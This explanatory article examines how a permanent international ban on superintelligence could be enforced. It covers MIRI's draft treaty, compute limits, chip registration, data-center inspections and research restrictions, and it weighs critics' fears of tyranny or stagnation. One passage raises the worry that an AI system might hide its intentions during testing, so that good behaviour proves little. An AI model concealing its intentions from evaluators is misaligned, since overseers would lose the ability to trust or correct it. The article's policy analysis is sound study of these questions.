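# Enforcing a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the dangers of the enforcement itself

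## What does it mean to forgo superintelligence for good, and why is the enforcement feared?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several large companies are trying to. Some researchers and campaigners think governments should stop them for decades at least, and perhaps for ever. An older word for deliberately not building a technology that people could build is relinquishment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, has drafted a treaty to bring this about. The basic reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, is that if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

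If MIRI is right that superintelligence threatens everyone no matter who builds it, a ban must bind every country to succeed. Some authority would therefore have to monitor every place where superintelligence could be developed and act against violators for as long as the ban lasts. Critics fear that an authority with such powers could become a permanent tyranny, or hold back science until humanity had lost most of what it might have achieved. Others doubt that the ban would hold. Advocates answer that enforcement needs much narrower powers than the critics imagine, and that the alternative may be extinction.

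### Pause, indefinite ban, permanent ban

People who talk about "stopping AI" often mean different things. A brief pause has an end date, usually some months away. An indefinite ban has no fixed end date. A permanent ban is one that nobody ever lifts. No government can guarantee that, because even if a legislature writes "for ever" into a statute, its successors can repeal it. A government can choose an indefinite ban, but it can't know whether the ban will turn out to be permanent.

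Matthew Barnett, a critic of long halts, considered legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose them. This wide range is a guess, but it shows that at least one opponent took the prospect seriously well before anyone had published a detailed treaty.

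### What a ban would act on

Anyone who wants to build advanced AI needs chips, training compute and algorithms. The chips are specialised processors that few firms can make. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to MIRI, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms are the methods the chips use to turn data into a working model.

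These inputs can substitute for one another, which makes a ban harder to design. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. He cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. If language models followed the same rate, the compute needed for a given result would halve eight times in six years, falling from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 4 × 10²². A legal limit on large training runs would therefore allow increasingly capable systems each year, unless someone kept lowering the limit or slowed the research. MIRI's draft provides for both measures.

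Training a model is the long and costly process that sets its internal numbers. Running the model means using those numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. The finished numbers are a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. Barnett thinks a human-level system might eventually fit on consumer devices, since the human brain uses 12 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms. Enforcers have their best chance before training finishes, because afterwards they may have to search for copies of the file.

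### Why survival does not settle the matter

Suppose that a ban works and humanity survives. Philosophers who study existential risk would not automatically call that a success. Nick Bostrom, who did much to found the field, counts as an existential catastrophe either the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent loss of its potential. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he sorted such catastrophes by what happens to "technological maturity", meaning roughly the most productivity and control over nature that any civilisation could feasibly reach:

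- human extinction, before humanity gets there;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives and never gets there;
- flawed realisation, in which it gets there in a form that is bad beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there in good shape and later ruins its prospects.

A ban that nobody ever lifts could cause permanent stagnation if humanity cannot get far without superintelligence, which is open to dispute. MIRI's draft explicitly allows narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and nobody knows how much progress such tools would make possible.

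Survivors could also lose their future in an "unrecoverable dystopia", which the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes in *The Precipice* as a world whose civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord divides these worlds by who wants them. The entry on dystopia in the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains that an enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, and gives North Korea as an arguable local example. Most critics of a ban have this kind of dystopia in mind when they warn of stable totalitarianism, which is total political control that nothing inside or outside can end.

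An undesired dystopia persists even though nobody wants it. The entry uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but none can safely leave it. A monitoring regime could drift towards a milder version of this if every state resented it but feared what would happen if it were the one to stop. In a desired dystopia, most people are content even though their world lacks nearly everything of value. People who grew up under a ban might be in that position if they thought their own level of health and wealth was the best available.

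How bad permanent stagnation would be depends on one's ethics. According to the entry, a classical utilitarian might count even a world where everyone forever enjoys the life of today's most privileged as a dystopia, because so much more was possible. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* rejects longtermism because of this kind of reasoning, objecting that by longtermist standards a peaceful and ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years would rank with nuclear war. A reader who agrees with the article can worry much less about stagnation but still has reason to fear tyranny, because that fear doesn't depend on a theory about the distant future.

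### The argument since 2000

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for relinquishment in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in *Wired* (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Their products might copy themselves, and a person might be able to make them with knowledge alone, without a rare material like uranium. He thought technical shields were as dangerous as the threat. He saw relinquishment as the only option left, which meant limiting the technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

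Joy wrote that nuclear technology had been comparatively easy to monitor because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and instruments can detect the radioactivity from bomb tests. The new technologies, however, were thoroughly commercial. He acknowledged that monitoring them would require a regime like the one for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", and that people would resist the loss of privacy. He still thought the problem could be solved, and he was encouraged by the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons.

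The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared Joy's view of the dangers and accepted relinquishment "at the right level", for example a rule against building devices that can replicate in a natural environment. But he objected to giving up whole fields, because the work would go underground and leave the least responsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. Kurzweil did not mention tyranny in this first reply, and he listed computer-assisted surveillance by the police among the protections he favoured.

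The Foresight Institute's *Panel discussion on GNR technologies held in Washington, D.C.* quotes Ray Kurzweil as saying in December 2001 that a halt would require "a Brave New World type of totalitarian government". In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told Congress that nanotechnology advances on hundreds of fronts, so nobody can give it up without giving up essentially all technology, and only a totalitarian state could impose that. His argument depends on the forbidden work growing out of ordinary work everywhere, so that policing it means policing nearly everyone. This describes superintelligence rather poorly as long as building it takes enormous stocks of chips from a handful of suppliers, but the description would fit better as the compute required fell.

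In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom stated the worry in general terms, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which help, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that continued technological development will produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

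Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, and said only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He argued that a general capacity to survive black balls would require far stronger policing and global governance, up to real-time surveillance of the whole world (he imagined citizens wearing cameras around their necks). But he also wrote that targeted measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, could protect against particular dangers. A ban on superintelligence targets one particular danger, so his paper does not show that it would need universal surveillance. Whether it would depends on how easy superintelligence is to make. A reply, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, rejects his remedy even assuming the hypothesis is true, arguing that a more powerful global government would probably raise existential risk overall.

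The argument returned to AI in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Thousands of people signed it. Alexander recounts in *Pause For Thought* that when effective altruists debated a pause later that year, the organisers could find nobody to defend the six-month proposal. Some participants wanted to delay the pause until just before AI became dangerous, some wanted it to last until a regulator was operating, some wanted a total stop, and some wanted no pause at all.

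Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, thought that most such treaties fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim answered that most treaties do some good without fully succeeding, and that none has yet led to global tyranny. Barnett, in the same debate, thought it plausible that only a global police state could sustain a halt for more than a few decades. Alexander called the fear of world dictatorship silly. He said that global treaties usually fail because states do not sign them or because they do not work, and that the public would drop a ban once it interfered with their laptops. Both he and Barnett expect a long ban to collapse without heavy coercion, but they disagree about whether governments would resort to it.

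In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI brought the case for a ban to a wide audience with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. In October, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. MIRI published a draft treaty in November.

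As of late 2026, that draft is still a proposal, and MIRI itself expects states to approach such a deal in stages, starting with modest joint commitments by the United States and China. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Muhammad Amir finds few credible advocates of freezing all AI forever. He considers the serious proposal to be a verified slowdown of the most capable systems once they cross agreed risk thresholds. He expects even that to fail, because neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other to comply.

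### How a temporary halt becomes lasting

Most people who want a ban want it to end eventually. MIRI's draft refers in its title to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and its purpose is to buy time for research into safe design. Even the enormous delays that philosophers have considered are meant to achieve something first. Barnett mentions William MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might reflect for a million years before taking irreversible steps, and an old calculation of Bostrom's that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth it to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. But a ban that lasts until safety is shown has no end date, so it is indefinite even if its supporters hope it will end.

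Barnett sees three routes to a lasting halt. Governments could write one into law from the start, out of a broad fear of AI like the present fear of human cloning. They could announce a short halt and keep extending it. Germany's nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months, but it became a plan to close every German reactor. Or they could leave AI legal and regulate it so strictly that nobody builds it. Building nuclear plants is still legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has been essentially flat since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening the rules.

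*Pause For Thought* adds the example of California, which in Alexander's view has managed to "effectively ban building houses" without a police state. The comparison partly supports the advocates' case, since regulation alone can stop an industry within one jurisdiction, especially when its product is too big to hide.

A short halt could turn into a long one. Chips would keep improving, so lifting the ban might release years of stored-up progress at once, a problem known as compute overhang. The longer the halt, the bigger the jump, and the more reason a government has to delay lifting the ban. People with other motives, such as fear for their jobs or a preference for the status quo, could also help prolong the halt.

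Barnett's most serious point is that he knows of no method that could strictly prove a new AI system safe. The main worry is that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination, in which case good behaviour in tests proves little. Without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, he doubts that developers could meet a "prove it safe" standard within decades, or perhaps centuries.

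Advocates can reply that they ask for less than proof. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for scientific consensus, and regulators approve medicines based on trials. But this reply works only if scientists could come to agree about a system that might be deceiving them. Manheim came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe that a policy would stay in force indefinitely once people agreed it had become irrelevant. He is probably right about that case, but Barnett worries that people would never reach that agreement.

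Under MIRI's draft treaty, signatories would review the agreement every three years, but fundamental changes would need consensus on an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. Either government could therefore keep the ban in place after the other was ready to lift it. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during those months the council and its technical body may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate.

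## What would a ban have to monitor in chips and data centers?

Enforcing the ban on a state would require knowing where its chips were and what they were doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, covers this in four articles. Article IV limits the computation used to train a model. Article V requires larger groups of AI chips to be moved into declared buildings, Article VI requires new chips to be tracked from the factory, and Article VII provides for checks on how the chips in the declared buildings are used. The council of the United States and China would set policy, and a Coalition Technical Body under it would coordinate the inspections.

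### How much training the draft allows

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone may do a smaller run without telling the authorities. Models that already exist may be given no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Many of these models are public downloads that no government can recall, but governments can still forbid large modifications to them.

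A company that wants to train in the middle band must first give the technical body access to its code and data, along with an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors must be in the building, and each side must approve the run in writing. The code may use only methods from an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

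Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

AI companies have recently discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each company wait at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the loss figures of his own company, Anthropic, and some reservations, including that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

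A loss limit would still catch a model that a FLOP limit would miss because it improved through better methods rather than more computation. Writing for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A curve of loss against release date doesn't show how much of the drop came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. But to the extent that better methods explain the drop, the draft's FLOP limit has in effect loosened since MIRI proposed it.

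The limit was strict from the start. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below all of these to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Newer models are well above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a disclosure by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. That ceiling is a hundred times the treaty's limit. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more.

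backslashN still read the figure as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because frontier training seems to need less of it than people had assumed. How bad the news is depends on the agreement. It matters a lot for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a rival proposal known as Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public. A secret project could then apply the best published methods to whatever chips it had. Under MIRI's draft, a project of that kind would have to manage on far less computation and without published advances, as long as the draft's separate limits on research held.

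### Why the line is at sixteen chips

A limit on training would be hard to enforce if anyone could privately own a large number of chips. Article V therefore covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by very fast links, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many.

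The number follows from a short calculation. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but good enough for training. Real training runs waste much of a chip's capacity, and Scher and colleagues assume that half of it does useful work. This brings the effective speed back to 990 trillion operations a second, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴, so

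time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴).

Sixteen chips together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The table applies the formula to clusters of other sizes. The times to 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and the registration dates come from Scher and colleagues, and the 10²⁶ column extends their arithmetic to the Anthropic figure.

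| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | When the draft expects such clusters to be on the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | year 2 |
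| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 3,200 years | never |

The owner of a small undeclared cluster could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, within about a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Reaching the banned level would take the same owner two years, which they call "somewhat impractical". The cluster limit is less effective at enforcing the cap on retraining old models, since 16 chips would reach that cap of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. The draft allows the cluster limit to be lowered later, perhaps to eight chips.

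Advocates often argue, as *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* does in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that states could probably find every relevant data center as long as a cutting-edge AI takes more than 100,000 chips to train. But according to the table's 10²⁶ column, 10,000 H100s could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about four months. To rule out another model like most of those Anthropic released in 2026, enforcers would have to be confident of finding sites a tenth of the size that the essay assumes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably do that, but they are much less sure about sites of 1,000 chips.

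### Finding the chips

New chips are the easier part to monitor because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that produces most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. ASML's lithography machine weighs 200 tons and is the size of a school bus. According to the supplement, copying this supply chain would likely take even an advanced country more than a decade, though China's domestic industry already makes some notable AI chips.

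Article VI would put inspectors at each stage of production, from the fabrication of memory and logic chips to the assembly of servers. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members of the treaty could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of factory equipment would need the council's unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues treat the two differently because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a country for many years after that country quit the treaty. The council could also cap the world's yearly chip output to prevent anyone from stockpiling enough for a fast breakout. Some of the same plants make smartphone chips, but inspectors could tell them apart because AI chips carry far more high-bandwidth memory and have specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

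The chips already in use are harder to account for. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to locate its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities if necessary, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property. A large data center could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it over the internet, as cloud customers do now.

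Most of this hardware is in the two countries that would lead the treaty. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. But Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued, delaying the treaty by a year would leave inspectors with more than three times as much computing power to track down.

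The methods that can detect a data center depend on its size. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that has its own substation and heavy transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can see. Running it on on-site generators would also be conspicuous, because powering even 10,000 chips would take about a tank truck of diesel every day. A hundred chips draw only 70 kilowatts, which would be unremarkable in many commercial buildings. At that size, satellites and electricity records are no use, and investigators have to rely on sales records, mandatory reports, interviews with technicians, tips from whistleblowers and police work against smugglers.

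Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, so this route alone could account for the low end of the estimate.

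The draft is also inconsistent about its deadline. Article V gives members 120 days to register every covered cluster, but in an appendix on locating chips, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to last until the second year. A cluster near the top of that range could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. When Scher and colleagues explain why tracking only new chips would not be enough, they write that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the total. That weakens a defense they could otherwise make, that small clusters hold a small share of the world's chips and registering the large ones first secures most of the computing power almost at once.

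### Inside a declared data center

Article VII gives inspectors continuous access to the declared buildings. They could install tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they were running on each group of chips, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. Chips might also carry mechanisms that report how they are used and let the council disable them remotely. If these measures did not give the technical body enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off.

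The closest existing model for such a system is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Sealing every chip in one 100,000-chip data center would take more than four times that many seals. Sealing servers instead would take about 1,400, if each held 72 chips as in a current Nvidia design. So the largest sites look manageable for an organisation of roughly the IAEA's size, although this comparison is little help in judging smaller clusters.

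Some industries already have permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors on site.

Nuclear inspectors can use a seal to show that nobody has opened a container of uranium, but a chip can be used to break the treaty without anyone touching it, so inspectors would need to know what it was computing. Some data centers belong to armies and intelligence agencies, which would not want foreigners to know what their chips were computing. The draft treaty lets the technical body use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might find this unfair.

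### Old models and new work

Checking for new training is the easier task, because training leaves physical traces. With 2025 methods, chips training a model exchange far more data with one another than chips running a finished one. Inspectors could require slow network cables between chips, so that the chips could still run models for customers but not train large ones.

Checking how people use a finished model is much harder. A model does the same kind of arithmetic on the same chips whether it is answering a tax question or working out a better way to train AI, so a person or a program has to examine what users ask and what the model answers. AI companies already do this to catch people seeking help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive that monitoring is, or whether it would stay reliable as models improved.

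In August 2025 they could largely set the problem aside, because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. It was enough to prevent new training. They warned that this would change if developers first built an AI that could automate much of AI development. Governments would then have to use more invasive methods to control the use of models as well as their training.

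By late 2026 the field had moved considerably closer to that point. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. In November, METR published the results of an unusually deep look inside the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the analysis found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

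Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that both sides were very uncertain how to interpret what they saw. Anthropic had invited these evaluators, who don't work for a rival government. Chinese inspectors in an American data center, or American inspectors in a Chinese one, could expect much more resistance.

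This undermines the draft's bargain with chip owners, which lets them keep running existing models under supervision. If those models can do useful AI research, any data center that serves them could be doing that research. The technical body would have to examine usage closely, permit only older and weaker models, or apply the rule that chips stay off when it can't verify their use. Scher and colleagues warned that waiting might make verification far more expensive, or even impossible. A government that wanted to adopt their draft today would first have to rework Article VII.

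### How ready the tools are

Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed possible tools in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and found that many of the ideal ones were not yet technically feasible. They thought physical access, such as sending inspectors into data centers, could often make up for this. MIRI's research agenda of May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Peter Barnett and Scher, 2025), still listed some basic questions as open, including what computing power would need monitoring after a halt began and how governments could make sure that nobody was using known chips to violate it. Two months later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) set out six layers of verification. Its main criticism of earlier work was that researchers had studied many separate mechanisms but had said little about how to combine them without creating new weak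 points.

Mechanisms built into the chips would reduce the need for inspectors, but they are not ready yet. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that versions able to resist a competent state working in secret would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure ones could be developed within months. Over a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and kept the same estimate. Factories would then have to build the mechanisms into new chips, or technicians would have to retrofit old ones, which might take another year or two.

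As of December 2026, the technical tools still aren't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a review by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert. He expects a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would mainly allow the data centers to turn back on. So a ban wouldn't have to wait for the technology, but until it arrived the public would lose many of the AI services that people already use, which MIRI's draft is meant to preserve.

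Some of the most practical recent work comes from people who want to slow AI companies without a full halt. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any limit milder than switching the chips off depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was checking.

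Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the audits might run. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which model and for how many hours. They judge that basic audits of these logs would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

An error of 6% may be tolerable for a slowdown. In one of their examples, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and auditors could detect a change that large despite the error. A ban needs much greater accuracy. If auditors failed to account for 6% of a 100,000-chip data center, those 6,000 chips could reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about two days. Auditing with a 6% error could support the slower and more cooperative schemes now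 under discussion, but enforcing MIRI's thresholds would still require inspectors, network limits or an off switch.

### The American rule on renting chips

The United States already regulates access to AI chips on a large scale, but to keep them from rivals rather than to prevent superintelligence. For years its export rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its controls did not apply to cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not legally import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a data center in a third country.

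A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies covered chips now needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and counts the combined capacity of linked data centers. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

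"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. The draft treaty uses the same measure and counts an H100 as 15,840 units, so the American threshold is about 758 H100s. That is 47 times the treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster, and enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The threshold is far too high for a government that wants to stop all training above the treaty's limit, though it may suit one that wants to keep a rival from training at the frontier.

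The rule shows that a government can write a numerical limit on computing power into law, apply it abroad and extend it from ownership to use. But it relies on licences and on companies investigating their own customers, and it has been in force for less than three weeks, so there is no record yet of how well it works. It also formally abolished an export classification that the previous administration had created in January 2025 for model weights, the files that hold a finished model.

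## Can knowledge of how to build advanced AI be suppressed?

Better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, so MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips and training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a ban on superintelligence cannot work without it.

### Why a compute limit is not enough

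Methods can improve suddenly, so governments may not see an advance coming in time to lower their limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Sixteen undeclared chips need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If a small group made another discovery of that size and kept it secret, it could use those chips to match the result of such a run in about 100 days.

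Researchers might also find a way to build superintelligence without deep learning (the training of large neural networks), which current AI depends on. Such a method might need far less hardware. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

*Why a research ban?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same case. It warns that if powerful AI could be trained on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to stop it would become onerous and would also fail sooner. So the advocates see a research ban partly as a way to avoid policing everyone's computers later.

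### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would make models much more capable, or much cheaper to develop;
- decentralized training, which spreads a run over many sites and could take it outside monitored buildings, along with methods designed to slip under the compute limits;
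- advances in the fabrication of AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip research is on the list because a more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which makes a data center easier to hide. A new way of making chips could also bypass the few factories that inspectors would be watching. The draft exempts particular applications, such as drug discovery, only as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities.

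A Research Controls division inside the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and they could not help with it elsewhere by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The wording is broad so that nobody can evade the rules by splitting up the work. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible.

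The treaty does not define the boundary between controlled and banned research. The division would set that boundary and could later change it or extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a field that changes this fast. But a graduate student could not tell from the treaty alone whether a thesis was legal, and a small international office would have considerable influence over what universities may teach.

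### How inspectors would check

Under Article IX, each government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them which research is banned and punishes those who do it. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who find a banned result by accident.

The international checks would mostly concern people. American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who used to do restricted research or now works close to it, with the person's own government sitting in to prevent misconduct. They could also track where these people work and place auditors inside risky organisations, such as former AI laboratories. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar method in the code for a permitted training run would also have evidence that somebody did forbidden research.

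Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also want rewards, since a ban would put many specialists out of work. Their model is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so they would not sell their skills.

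### How many people would the authorities have to watch?

In the draft, Scher and colleagues roughly estimate the staff of top AI companies at 5,000. They added up the contributors credited on six leading models, which came to 2,708, and raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no such lists. The number of people who matter most may be far smaller. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model.

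*Why a research ban?* offers a guess that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would stop perhaps 99.9% of people. The table applies that guess to each headcount. It also shows how many people officials would have to interview each day to reach everyone once a year, assuming 250 working days. The last row assumes ten million people, based on an estimate of millions to tens of millions.

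| Group | Estimated size | Interviews per working day | People left undeterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key people in frontier development | hundreds | up to 4 | fewer than 1 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280 | 70 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | 10 million | 40,000 | 10,000 |

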